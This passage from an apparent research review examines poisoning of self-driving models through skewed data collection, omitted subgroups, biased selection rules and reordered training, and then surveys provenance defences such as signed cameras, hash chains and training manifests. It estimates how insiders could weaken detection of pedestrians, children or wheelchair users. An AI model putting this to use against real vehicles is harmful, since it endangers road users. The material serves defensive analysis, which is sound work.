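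Yang and colleagues also explain this mathematically, using linear regression in place of a neural network. When the pattern is strong compared with the random variation around it, the learned association jumps as soon as the number of examples rises above zero, rather than growing in proportion to that number. This fits the earlier point about agreement, since the pattern is a perfect predictor even in a few examples if they all agree.

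Those images were edited, but a smaller experiment in the same paper, unrelated to driving, tests skewed collection. It uses NICO++, a set of photos each labelled with an object class and a context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. For each trial, Yang and colleagues removed every training photo with a particular context, then put back a few that all belonged to one class. A network might then see autumn only in photos of aeroplanes. They left the photos unedited and the labels correct. In five of nine trials, putting back ten such photos, under 0.02% of the training set, made the network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that context as the chosen class.

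The figure of ten photos does not include the photos that were removed. To make autumn a perfect predictor of aeroplanes, the experimenters first had to remove all the other autumn photos, which could easily mean thousands in a dataset of 55,838 images and six contexts. Someone who brings their own billboard can skip this step because there are no clean examples to remove. In four of the nine trials, ten photos had no significant effect, so even a perfect cue does not always work.

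### False cues in driving models that nobody attacked

Driving models seem able to learn false cues even when nobody plants them. Researchers call this shortcut learning or causal confusion, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes it as an open challenge for end-to-end driving, in which one model turns sensor data into a planned path. The danger is greatest for models that learn by imitating recorded drivers, because the recording shows what the driver did but not why.

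*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an end-to-end model called VAD-tiny on real driving from the nuScenes dataset. The model's planned path differed from the human driver's by 0.74 metres on average. When the researchers changed only the car's own speed in the input, setting it to zero, the error rose to 6.94 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 4.02%. They interpret this as heavy reliance on a shortcut. The model does seem to rely heavily on speed, but speed is a poor example of a false cue because it affects where the car will be in three seconds. Setting the speed to zero in a moving scene also gives the model a combination of inputs that it has almost never been given before.

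Another result from Tang and colleagues is closer to skewed collection. About 75% of nuScenes scenes show straight driving, and VAD-tiny's average error was 0.75 metres on those scenes and 1.07 metres on turns. They suggest that the imbalance teaches a model to treat going straight as the default. Turns may be harder, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because their modified model, trained on the same data, had an error of only 0.69 metres on turns.

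*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for reliance on particular objects in SparseDrive, another planner trained on nuScenes. The researchers deleted detected objects from the planner's internal description of the scene one at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. They then used geometry and motion to classify each object as physically relevant, such as a car ahead, or irrelevant, such as a stationary object well off the route. On average, relevant objects moved the plan 9.5 times as far as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object moved it as much as a relevant one did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard measures of path error by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the reliance.

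An object's position doesn't always show whether it is relevant, since an ambulance parked off the route can be a good reason to slow down. Still, the audit makes it more plausible that the billboard result would hold outside a simulator, because a planner trained on real recordings sometimes responds to roadside objects that have no bearing on its path, even though nobody deliberately made those objects predictive.

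### Objects, lane markings and trajectories as triggers

Most success rates from the much larger literature on backdoors with real-world triggers do not apply to an attacker who can only choose what to record. Many of those attacks use false labels, which teach the network the wrong answer directly. Others keep the labels true but edit the recordings, often adding a pattern optimised for the attack.

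Most research on poisoning with physical objects relies on false labels. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, with and without everyday objects such as sunglasses and bandanas, and assigned a false identity to the photos that included an object. When these photos made up a quarter of the training data, six of the seven objects caused one face-recognition network to misidentify the wearer at least 98% of the time. Earrings worked only 69% of the time, because the network relied less on the edges of the face. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the trigger is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online. The researchers left their videos of volunteers unaltered but falsified the labels, drawing a box around everyone except the person in that shirt so that a detector would learn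 to ignore the wearer.

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public photo collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that already appear together, without taking new photos. Their method builds a graph that links objects by how many photos they share. An object with many strong links, such as a pair of jeans, is a candidate trigger. The method then picks classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another, so that the network doesn't confuse them. The photos and labels are genuine up to this point, but the attack itself relabels photos, for instance by calling every table with a pencil on it a chair. The finding also applies to skewed collection, because it shows that large datasets already contain enough natural pairings to build a cue from. It does not establish whether selecting among those pairings would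 work with true labels.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) tests physical triggers with correct labels on faces and animals, and reports that earlier work with physical triggers had nearly always changed the labels. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describes physical triggers as sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The billboards in CARLA still worked after being moved a few metres, but that was in a simulator, where dirty lenses don't degrade the images.

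*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an attack in which the annotations are correct and the trigger is hidden from a human inspecting the poisoned images. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to add mud or traffic cones to 10% of the training images, and changed the lane labels to match the error they wanted, such as a sideways shift of 60 pixels. On one detector, digitally added mud produced the shift 74% of the time. Real cones on closed roads, by day and by night, produced it in 57 of 100 images. This is evidence that real objects can trigger a backdoor trained on edited pictures, but the training still depended on false labels. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) also alters both images and labels, to attack models that assign every pixel to a category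 such as road or pedestrian.

The trigger can also be the way another vehicle moves. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, slightly changed a vehicle's recorded path, gave it a false future path, and then bent the road layout until that future path looked correct. To anyone checking the sample, the fabricated drive would look plausible.

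Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, staged manoeuvres in the MetaDrive simulator as triggers for end-to-end agents that learn from stored driving. In one example, two cars overtake the victim at the same time and the victim swerves left. The attackers changed the victim's recorded action and the reward for it, so this is far from skewed collection. At first, a single overtaking car also set off the swerve. The researchers had to add counterexamples, similar scenes with correct actions, to confine the swerve to the exact trigger, as we would expect from the log-evidence calculation.

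The most informative of these studies here are those that keep the labels correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* uses a simple racing game, with a red patch of three by three pixels as the trigger. It adds the patch to 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, without changing any action. The trained driver then accelerated almost every time the patch appeared, and its normal score stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned driver's. Apart from the editing, the billboards have the same structure, since in both cases a feature appears only alongside one correct label.

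Two studies use real driving data. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) added a cluster of 250 lidar points to cars in KITTI, a public dataset, without changing the labels. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the same cluster made one detector misclassify its targets, pedestrians and cyclists, as cars 73% of the time. The cluster was optimised on a substitute network and inserted digitally. The paper describes it as physically plausible but leaves open whether a real object would work. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. It inserted an oncoming delivery rider into the first four frames of nuScenes clips and left the next four unchanged, so the rider vanishes. With 5% of the clips (about 1,400) poisoned, the model predicted an empty road in 92.5% of tests, and in 86.2% the planner that used those predictions also drove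 on when it should have slowed. The unchanged frames serve as the labels, so the labels are genuine, but each poisoned clip shows something that did not occur.

Sorted by what the attackers altered, the studies look like this:

| Study | Trigger or cue | Recordings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Billboards at traffic lights | Unedited, from a simulator | True |
| Yang and colleagues (NICO++ test) | Context of a photo | Unedited | True |
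| Wenger and colleagues, 2020 | Objects worn on the face | Unedited | False |
| Wenger and colleagues, 2022 | Objects that appear together | Unedited | False |
| *Dangerous Cloaking* | T-shirt | Unedited | Wearer's box missing |
| Chen and colleagues | Movements of other cars | Staged in a simulator | False actions and rewards |
| *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* | Red patch | Edited | True |
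| Parsons and Li | Cluster of lidar points | Edited | True |
| Shuai and colleagues | Delivery rider | Edited | Unchanged |
| *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems* | Hidden trigger on the road | Edited | True |
| Liao and colleagues | Mud or cones | Edited | False |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | A vehicle's path | Edited | False, made to look true |
| *Poisoning the Pixels* | Patch or sticker | Edited | False |

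Only the top two rows meet the definition of skewed collection. One comes from a simulator and the other from a photo collection with no driving in it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the billboard experiment on real driving data, or on an end-to-end driving model, in the six years since it appeared. The closest work on end-to-end models is a common stress test that still involves editing the images. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), for example, overlays small icons on CARLA frames to match the expert driver's actions, leaves the actions unchanged, and checks whether a model learns to rely on the icons. A proper replication would not need billboards. Someone could search a public driving dataset for objects that appear together, as Wenger and colleagues did with photos, and keep or drop clips until one object predicted another. They would leave every label unchanged, then test the trained model on clips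 where only one of the two objects appears.

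## Missing and over-supplied events: changing what the model sees often

An attacker who can choose which clips to keep can change how the trained network handles a category of object by making it rarer or more common in the data, without adding a false cue or altering the scenes. Researchers have used real driving data to measure the effect of accidental gaps. The experiments on deliberate omission, subgroups, selection and ordering all used other tasks, such as recognising small images or classifying comments, so applying their results to driving takes some guesswork.

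### How a changed frequency shifts the scores

Take a network that scores how likely an image is to contain a certain category of object. Suppose that it is calibrated, so that 70% of the images it scores at 0.7 really do contain one. Bayes' rule splits such a score into the category's general frequency and the evidence in the particular image. In odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no), the two multiply:

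odds given the image = odds from frequency alone × strength of the evidence in the image

Logarithms turn this into a sum, as they did for the billboards. Write π for the category's true share of driving and π′ for its share of the training data. If the attacker changes only the number of examples, and the remaining ones look like a fair sample of the originals, the evidence term is the same in both cases and cancels out:

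model's log-odds − true log-odds = ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) defines this as label shift, where the frequency of the classes changes but the appearance of the images within each class stays the same.

Suppose an attacker cuts a category from 2% of the data to 0.5%. The category's log-odds fall from −3.89 to −5.29, so the score of every image falls by 1.40 in log-odds, which divides the odds by about four. If the car's threshold for "object present" is a score of 0.5, it now detects an object only when the true probability is at least 0.80.

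| True probability that the object is there | Score after the cut |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |

Over-supplying a category has the opposite effect. Raising its share of the training data from 0.5% to 2% adds 1.40 to the model's log-odds for that category. A car set to react at a predicted probability of 0.50 then reacts to anything with a true probability above 0.20, so it brakes more often for objects that aren't there.

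The cut has little effect on clear images, because their evidence is so strong that 1.40 makes little difference. It changes the decision only for objects with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.80, most of which are dark, distant or partly hidden. For a rough estimate, suppose that the network reduces each image to a single number, and that this number follows one bell curve for images with the object and another, equally wide, for images without it. If the centres of the curves are six standard deviations apart, as they might be for a nearby pedestrian in daylight, the cut raises the share of missed objects from 0.9% to 1.7%. If they are three apart, as they might be for a distant figure at night, it raises the share from 42% to 60%.

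Real networks are often poorly calibrated, and engineers don't have to use 0.5 as the threshold. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking of the images, so if engineers choose the threshold that catches 95% of the objects in a validation set, they cancel the shift without knowing it.

This doesn't work when the attacker thins out only part of a class. In the fictional fleet's swapped clips, pedestrians made up 20% of the data before and after, so there was no overall shift to cancel. At night, however, their share fell from 20% to 2%, a shift of −2.51, so a score of 0.5 meant a true probability of 0.92. By day, the shift was +0.43, so no single threshold for pedestrians can correct both.

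### Why a missing category is worse than a rare one

If π′ is zero, the formula gives a shift of minus infinity, which no threshold can correct. The bigger problem is that the network has no examples of the category to learn from, whereas it has at least a few for a rare category.

Xu's experiment on BDD100K, a public dataset of 100,000 driving images, illustrates this, though it involved no attacker. Xu trained five versions of YOLOv5s, a small object detector, each on 40,000 images with a different mix of day and night, and tested them only on night images. The score is mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

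| Night images in training | Day images in training | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 31.8% |
| 5,000 | 35,000 | 41.9% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 43.4% |
| 15,000 | 25,000 | 44.1% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5% |

The first 5,000 night images added 10.1 points, and the next 15,000 added only 3.6. An attacker who cut night driving from a quarter of this dataset to an eighth would have done about a quarter as much damage as one who removed it completely. With no night images, the detector still kept 70% of its best score, so much of what it learned from daytime images carried over.

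The log-odds formula doesn't predict these losses, because darkness changes what the objects look like as well as how common they are. Xu used the same random seed throughout, so the small differences between the later rows could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. The main limitation for judging omission is that Xu tested nothing between 0 and 5,000 images, where the curve could take almost any shape. Wheelchair users at night fall in that range, since they make up 0.2% of the fictional fleet's clips, which would be 80 images in a set of 40,000.

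*A\*3D Dataset* (2019) makes a similar comparison for 3D detection, in which the network must also estimate each object's size and distance. It compares models trained on day images, night images and both, with twice as many day images as night ones. The model trained only on night images performed about as well at night as the one trained on both, with about a third as many examples. Performance at night seems to depend more on having night images in the dataset than on the dataset's size.

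### Skew that nobody planned

The effect of geography is harder to isolate. *MonoCT* (2025) reports that 3D detectors trained only on nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) or only on Lyft's data (Palo Alto) do significantly worse on KITTI (Germany). Differences in traffic may be part of the reason. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) maps where objects appear around the car in four datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo's, and finds that object positions differ significantly between datasets.

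But the cars and sensors differ too. *GBlobs* (2025) points out that each arrangement of lidar sensors samples a scene in a different pattern, which biases a detector towards its training data. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) compares cameras mounted on a subcompact car and on an SUV in the CARLA simulator, and reports that changing the camera set-up alone reduced accuracy significantly. A defender who finds that a model fails in one city should therefore check which cars recorded the data there before blaming the choice of streets.

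The most detailed measurements of accidental gaps concern pedestrians. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight existing pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four real-world datasets, after labelling the people in them by age and gender. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Darkness made both figures worse:

| | Children missed | Adults missed |
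|---|---|---|
| Day | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| Night | 63.2% | 37.7% |

The night figures for children come from only about 70 children. Differences by gender and skin tone were small and not significant overall, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a significant difference. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises several studies of these differences. Two found that detectors miss children more often, and two found the same for people with darker skin, but the results on gender were mixed.

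Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because children are small and take up fewer pixels. The detectors missed small figures of all ages. Rarity may also contribute, since children were only 591 of the 20,115 people in the test data and may be rare in the training data too. But Li and colleagues didn't vary the training data. Measuring how much of the gap between children and adults comes from frequency would require training the same detector with and without the images of children.

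An overall score can hide the gap between adults and children, whatever its cause. Faster R-CNN, one of the better detectors, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, but its overall miss rate was only about 5.9%. An attacker who made children rarer in the data could widen this gap, and most people would probably attribute the result to the weakness that already existed.

A gap in weather data can also make it impossible to measure the gap's effects. Li and colleagues found only 277 images with rain, compared with 3,800 without, and too few with fog or snow to analyse.

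### Leaving out a few chosen examples

Accidental gaps tend to be broad, but an attacker can choose exactly which examples to leave out. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) picked one test item at a time and tried to make a model misclassify it only by omitting training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on 400 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, then removed 20 of the images and retrained it. When they knew the network's exact configuration, the retrained network misclassified the image they had targeted in every trial. A similar attack on a collection of 50,000 film reviews succeeded 80% of the time. Each attack removed at most the square root of the number of examples, which for the reviews is about 220, or less than 0.5%. The models' overall accuracy hardly changed.

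The attack was much less reliable when the attacker didn't know the configuration. On the digits, the success rate fell to 45% with the best method. The attack succeeded 14% to 25% of the time against three larger, pretrained networks that were learning from 2,500 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. On two of those networks, it still did better than established poisoning attacks, averaging 14.5% compared with their 8.5%.

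Barash and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the result. It applies when many of the examples in the region of similar examples around the target belong to the class the attacker wants the model to choose. If the attacker removes the neighbours that belong to the correct class, a learner that fits the remaining data well will tend to apply the wrong label across the region.

The harm from omitting clips depends on which similar clips remain in the training data. If there are no clips of wheelchair users at night, the most similar ones might show cyclists and pedestrians in the dark. A network that mistakes a wheelchair user for a cyclist still detects a person, and the car still slows down. If the most similar clips show shopping trolleys and street furniture instead, the car might not slow down.

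These success rates may not carry over directly to driving. Each attack targeted a single test item, and a car never receives exactly the same image twice. The attackers could also see the whole training set and remove anything from it. An insider who controls selection could do this, but a driver could not. Barash and colleagues add that a defender who knows how large the dataset should be might notice the omission. This would catch only an attacker who didn't replace the missing clips.

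### Which subgroups are easiest to harm?

An attacker who wants a car to fail on the road would aim at a subgroup instead of a single image. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks of this kind. In one attack, adding 126 examples to the CIFAR-10 training data raised the error rate on one subgroup to 74%, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same. The added examples had false labels, as did most of those in the follow-up work, so this research is more useful for comparing subgroups than for estimating what true recordings could do.

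Some subgroups are far easier to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measured how many poisoned examples it took to make a simple linear classifier misclassify half of a subgroup. It covered more than 12,000 subgroups in artificial datasets and 2,736 in US census records. In one artificial dataset with two clearly separated classes, the easiest subgroup required poison equal to just over 5% of the training set, and the hardest just under 36%.

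A quantity that Rose and colleagues call the loss difference predicted how hard a subgroup was to attack, while the subgroup's size and the classifier's original accuracy on it did not. To calculate it, they generated classifiers that got at least half of the subgroup wrong, picked the one that did best on the clean training data, and measured how much worse it did on that data than the original classifier. A small difference means that a model can fail on the subgroup without failing on much else, so little in the clean data counteracts the poison. One subgroup could require twice as much poison as another of similar size, accuracy and distance from the classifier's boundary because of the data around it.

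In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. In 1,626 experiments, they flipped labels within subgroups of census records, online comments and celebrity photos. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, especially on medium-sized subgroups. For a subgroup of 314 non-toxic comments related to Buddhism, the attack lowered the accuracy of the smallest language model by 2 percentage points and that of a larger one by 82. The smallest subgroups were hard to poison in any model, and accuracy fell by an average of 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photos.

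Gupta and colleagues found that larger subgroups were easier to poison, while Rose and colleagues found that subgroup size made no difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed. Gupta and colleagues set the number of flipped labels in proportion to the subgroup, so larger subgroups received more poison. Rose and colleagues measured the poison needed as a share of the whole training set, and they used only linear models.

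The resistance of small subgroups to false labels does not show that removing examples of wheelchair users at night would be harmless. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not generalise the false labels across such small groups. If a network handles a small subgroup mainly through what it learned from larger, similar ones, removing the subgroup might not do much harm either. But a network that depends on those few examples would lose everything it learned from them, and removing them all is easy because there are so few. Nobody seems to have tested which of these happens in a driving model. The loss difference is a reason to start with subgroups that a model could get wrong while still handling everything else well.

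### What withholding clips costs

Suppose that 20 of the fictional fleet's 250 cars withhold every clip of a wheelchair user at night. If such encounters are spread evenly, each car records 0.8 of these clips on average, so the total falls by only 16, from 200 to 184. The formula translates such losses into shifts:

| Who withholds the clips | Clips left | Shift in log-odds | True probability needed for a score of 0.5 |
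|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary cars | 184 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| 125 ordinary cars | 100 | −0.69 | 0.67 |
| The contractor's 25 night-shift cars | 50 | −1.39 | 0.80 |
| An insider who controls selection | 0 | No finite value | None is high enough |

Omitting clips is a poor attack for drivers. Even if twenty of them coordinated, the effect would be too small to matter, and halving the number of clips in the category would take half the fleet. The contractor from the threat model could remove far more because the category is concentrated in its night shifts. Its 25 cars recorded 150 of the 200 clips, as many as 188 ordinary cars would.

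Adding clips takes far fewer cars than removing them. Doubling the category takes 200 extra clips, half of what one car contributes, while halving it takes 125 cars. The doubling shifts the log-odds by +0.69, so the car would react to anything with a true probability above about 0.33. This assumes that the new clips resemble a fair sample of the category, which clips from one car probably wouldn't. If they all show the same person on the same street, the network may learn very little from them about other wheelchair users, and would then score those users lower than the formula predicts.

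### Selection multiplies small shares

Selection rules can change frequencies more than any driver could. Suppose that a certain kind of clip makes up a fraction f of the raw recordings, and that the rules are w times as likely to keep it as any other clip. Its share of the training set is then

share after selection = w × f / (w × f + 1 − f)

If f is 0.1% and w is 20, the share is 1.96%. Selection adds ln w (here 3.00) to the log-odds, however rare the clips were originally.

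Engineers use this to get enough examples of rare events, but an insider could instead make the rules 20 times *less* likely to keep the clips. This subtracts 3.00 from the model's log-odds, so the model gives a score of 0.5 only when the true probability is 0.95. The cars still record everything, so the raw data would look normal to anyone who counted the events in it.

Outsiders can't set w, but they may be able to supply clips that the rules favour. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on active learning, in which the model helps choose the most informative examples for people to label. A common method picks the images the model is least certain about.

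Zhi and colleagues started with trained image classifiers and a pool of new, distorted images that the classifiers got wrong. They poisoned 0.5% of the pool by adding a faint wave pattern to images of one class, leaving the labels correct. They then varied the noise, blur and brightness of those images and kept the versions that made the classifier least certain. Over ten rounds, the selection rule picked 10% of the pool for labelling and training.

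On CIFAR-10, selection by entropy, the most common uncertainty measure, picked 29.1% of the poisoned images before the adjustments and 89.4% after. With the adjustments, poisoned images made up about 4.5% of the selected images, nine times their share of the pool. The final model assigned images with the wave pattern to the attacker's class 43.7% of the time, compared with 29.7% without the adjustments and about 16% when selection was random. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall, so normal testing would not have revealed the attack.

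An important weakness of the attack is that Zhi and colleagues needed the parameters of the model that selected the images. When they prepared the images on a different model, the attack did no better than random selection, because the two models were uncertain about different images. Another uncertainty measure, based only on the gap between the top two classes, selected just 35.5% of the adjusted images. They suggest mixing or randomising the selection rules so that an attacker can't prepare for any one of them.

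These images were edited, so this is not skewed collection. An attacker limited to genuine recordings couldn't change the pixels and would have to find real scenes that confuse the model. But fleets also select clips by simple triggers such as emergency braking, and predicting those doesn't require the model's parameters. Filtering out unusual clips is also a weak defense, because the selection is meant to find them.

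### Changing only the order

In the extreme case, the attacker leaves the dataset alone and changes only the order in which the network receives it. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the data in small batches and adjusts the network's weights a little after each one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, show why the order matters. Let g be the gradient of a batch's error, H the rate at which that gradient changes as the weights change, and η (eta) the size of each step. After two batches, the weights are approximately

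starting weights − η × (g₁ + g₂) + η² × H₂g₁

If the two batches are swapped, the middle term stays the same, but the last one becomes η² × H₁g₂. The difference is tiny for two batches but can build up over thousands. Ordinary training shuffles the data, which tends to average out these differences. The attacker replaces that random order with a harmful one.

Shumailov and colleagues changed the order of whole batches while training a network on CIFAR-10. When the batches always contained the same images, the network's accuracy fell from its usual 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the batches were drawn afresh for each pass through the data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so this attack may not be much of a threat in normal training. Moving individual images between batches did far more damage. Sorting the images by how badly a second network handled them reduced accuracy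 to roughly the level of random guessing.

Shumailov and colleagues created a backdoor this way. They worked out how the network's weights would change if it trained on images with a trigger, a large flag-like pattern, and then searched for batches of ordinary images that would change the weights in nearly the same way. The network never trained on an image with the trigger, but it assigned such images to the attacker's class 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the network, and up to 68% of the time without access. The usual rate was about 10%. The results varied widely between classes, and a trigger made of white lines never exceeded 34%.

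The backdoor does slightly more than reorder the data, because it also repeats some images and leaves others out. A log of the images the network received could reveal this, but the stored dataset would look normal. The attacks that only reorder the data don't even change how often the network receives each image. All of these attacks require control over the software or storage that feeds data to the network during training, which is well beyond the access that drivers and contractors have. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their shuffling came from, to guard against someone who has that control.

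## Provenance records: what they can and cannot prove

A provenance record is a tamper-evident account of where a recording came from and what happened to it afterwards, and it can follow a clip from the camera to the training run. A developer also needs a tamper-evident record to show where the randomness in a shuffle came from. Provenance records are good at exposing forged and edited clips, but skewed collection involves neither, so the defender also needs records of what the cars did not record and what the company discarded.

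In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and their counterparts in the UK, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. The guidance covers AI in general, but most of its recommendations on provenance also apply to driving data.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An engineer who stored a clip's hash can therefore tell later whether the clip has changed. The agencies recommend using hashes to check data in storage and in transit. They also advise anyone who downloads a public dataset to discard items whose hashes don't match.

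Someone who can replace a clip can often replace the hash stored beside it, so the hash needs a digital signature. The signer combines the hash with a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The NSA and partner agencies recommend signing the original data, having whoever revises it later sign the revision, and using signature methods that should withstand quantum computers.

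An append-only log accepts new entries but reveals any attempt to change or remove old ones. In its simplest form, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so altering one breaks every link after it. Larger logs use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then pairs up the results and hashes them again, repeating until a single hash called the root remains. Proving that one clip is among the fictional fleet's 100,000 takes 17 hashes, about half a kilobyte, because 17 doublings cover 100,000 entries.

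The root should be published outside the company. Otherwise, an insider who controlled the whole log could rebuild it from the beginning, and every link would look correct. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only log partly so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected.

### From the camera to the training run

If a car's main computer signs the recordings, someone could connect a device that feeds it false video and get a valid signature. Signing inside the camera prevents this. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes how Apple does this for photographs. The camera sensor generates its own keys in the factory, and Apple says the private key never leaves the sensor. The sensor signs the raw image along with a digest of the time and other details, and a separate secure processor then signs that signature. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a way to protect the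 connection between the sensor and the main chip. The two verify each other before exchanging images, and a code attached to each frame or packet reveals any change made in transit.

The recorded time and position also need protection. A device's own clock is easy to change, but Starling Lab's *5G Network Attestation* describes sending a recording's hash to an outside server, which gives a timestamp that is much harder to manipulate. Bee Maps' *Why the Bee Knows Exactly Where It Is* (2026) describes a Hivemapper network dashcam that determines its position by combining satellite signals with motion sensors, depth measurements from two cameras and the apparent movement of the image. The company combines these for accuracy rather than security, but a forger would have to make them all agree.

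European lorries already record who is driving. The European Commission's *Tachograph* says that drivers must insert a personal chip card before setting off, and that the card stores at least 56 days of their activity. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it is essential that nobody holds two valid cards. The same rule would matter in a fleet that collects driving data, where one person with two identities could pass for two independent sources of data.

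After delivery, the log should record every edit and every decision to keep or discard a clip. The agencies recommend storing a permanently cropped or resized item as a new entry and documenting the change. For selection, the log should include the version of each rule, with its thresholds and the weights of any network that scores clips. An auditor can then run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list the clips that only one version keeps. This is probably the most direct way to detect an insider who changed a threshold, but it works only if the company still has the recordings, or at least the scores.

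The last record is a manifest, a signed list of what a training run used. It should include the hash of every clip, the weight each clip received and the random seed that set the order, so that an auditor can reproduce the order and look for the repeated and missing images that the ordering attacks produce. NSA and partner agencies recommend checking the data store's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

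*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a working version of this last part, built at Intel Labs. The software hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of training. It runs the stage in a hardware-protected area of the processor, then signs a record of what happened and adds it to an append-only log. Each record also contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data. The prototype handled two text models, but extending it to the graphics processors that do most modern training remains difficult.

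### One clip and its record

The record below is for a clip of a wheelchair user crossing at night, made by one of the contractor's 25 cars.

| Field | Entry | What a mismatch could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Camera key of car 173 | A clip from an unregistered camera |
| Sequence number | 212 | A deleted clip |
| Hash of the recording | 9f3a… | An edit after capture |
| Hash of the previous record | 41c7… | A removed or reordered record |
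| Time | 14 November 2026, 21:42 | An old clip passed off as new |
| Latest public log root | Published at 21:30 | A record prepared in advance |
| Position and speed | Mill Street crossing, 18 km/h | A clip from another place |
| Driver | Pseudonym D-58 | One person behind several "sources" |
| Assigned route | Route 31, logged on 10 November | A detour |
| Recording trigger | Person in road, version 14 | A trigger that someone narrowed |
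| Selection rule | Kept by version 9 | A threshold that someone changed |
| Edits | Face blurred, signed by the privacy team | An undocumented change |
| Training run | Manifest 27 | A clip dropped or swapped after approval |

The software first checks the signature against the register of 250 cameras and recomputes the hash. It then confirms that clips 211 and 213 exist and that the links between them hold. The outside server received the record at 21:49. Nobody could have known the 21:30 root before its publication, so the car must have signed the record between 21:30 and 21:49.

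The clip can then be compared with outside records. It shows a crossing with a traffic light and a bus stop, which matches the map. The road looks wet, and a weather station two kilometres away measured rain from 21:00. Car 88 passed at 21:55 and recorded the same wet street and scaffolding, but not the wheelchair user. These records support the clip's place, weather and rough time, but not the event itself.

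In Hivemapper's example of a similar position check, three dashcams report driving along the same San Francisco avenue. Two detect overlapping sets of nearby radio hotspots, while the third detects entirely different ones. The network has a person review the third dashcam's images before using them.

Finally, the software confirms that selection rule 9 keeps this clip and that manifest 27 lists the blurred version. The agencies recommend checking that such metadata is complete and consistent before training. A record with no driver or position is a reason to hold the clip back, although a tunnel or a broken antenna could explain a missing position.

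Now suppose the contractor paid the wheelchair user to cross there, in front of a particular billboard, every night for a month. Every check above would still pass, because the camera was genuine, the person really crossed and nobody altered the recording. The billboards in the simulator experiment would likewise have been just as effective if a tamper-proof camera had signed every frame. The NSA and partner agencies similarly warn that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, can't by themselves show that the content is "true", though they help to establish authenticity.

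The signature can still help expose a staged scene, because it ties the clip to a place, a time and a driver. Thirty clips that driver D-58 recorded at one crossing are much easier to notice than thirty clips of unknown origin. But someone has to look for the pattern, and a patient attacker would use more crossings and more drivers.

### Making absence visible

To notice missing clips, a defender needs different records, ones they can use to predict which clips should exist. The agencies recommend representative training data and regular audits, but their advice on provenance concerns data already collected.

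Sequence numbers can reveal that someone deleted a clip after recording. If the camera numbers and signs each clip as it is recorded, removing clip 212 leaves a gap between 211 and 213. In a hash chain, the record for 213 also contains the hash of 212, which is further proof that 212 existed.

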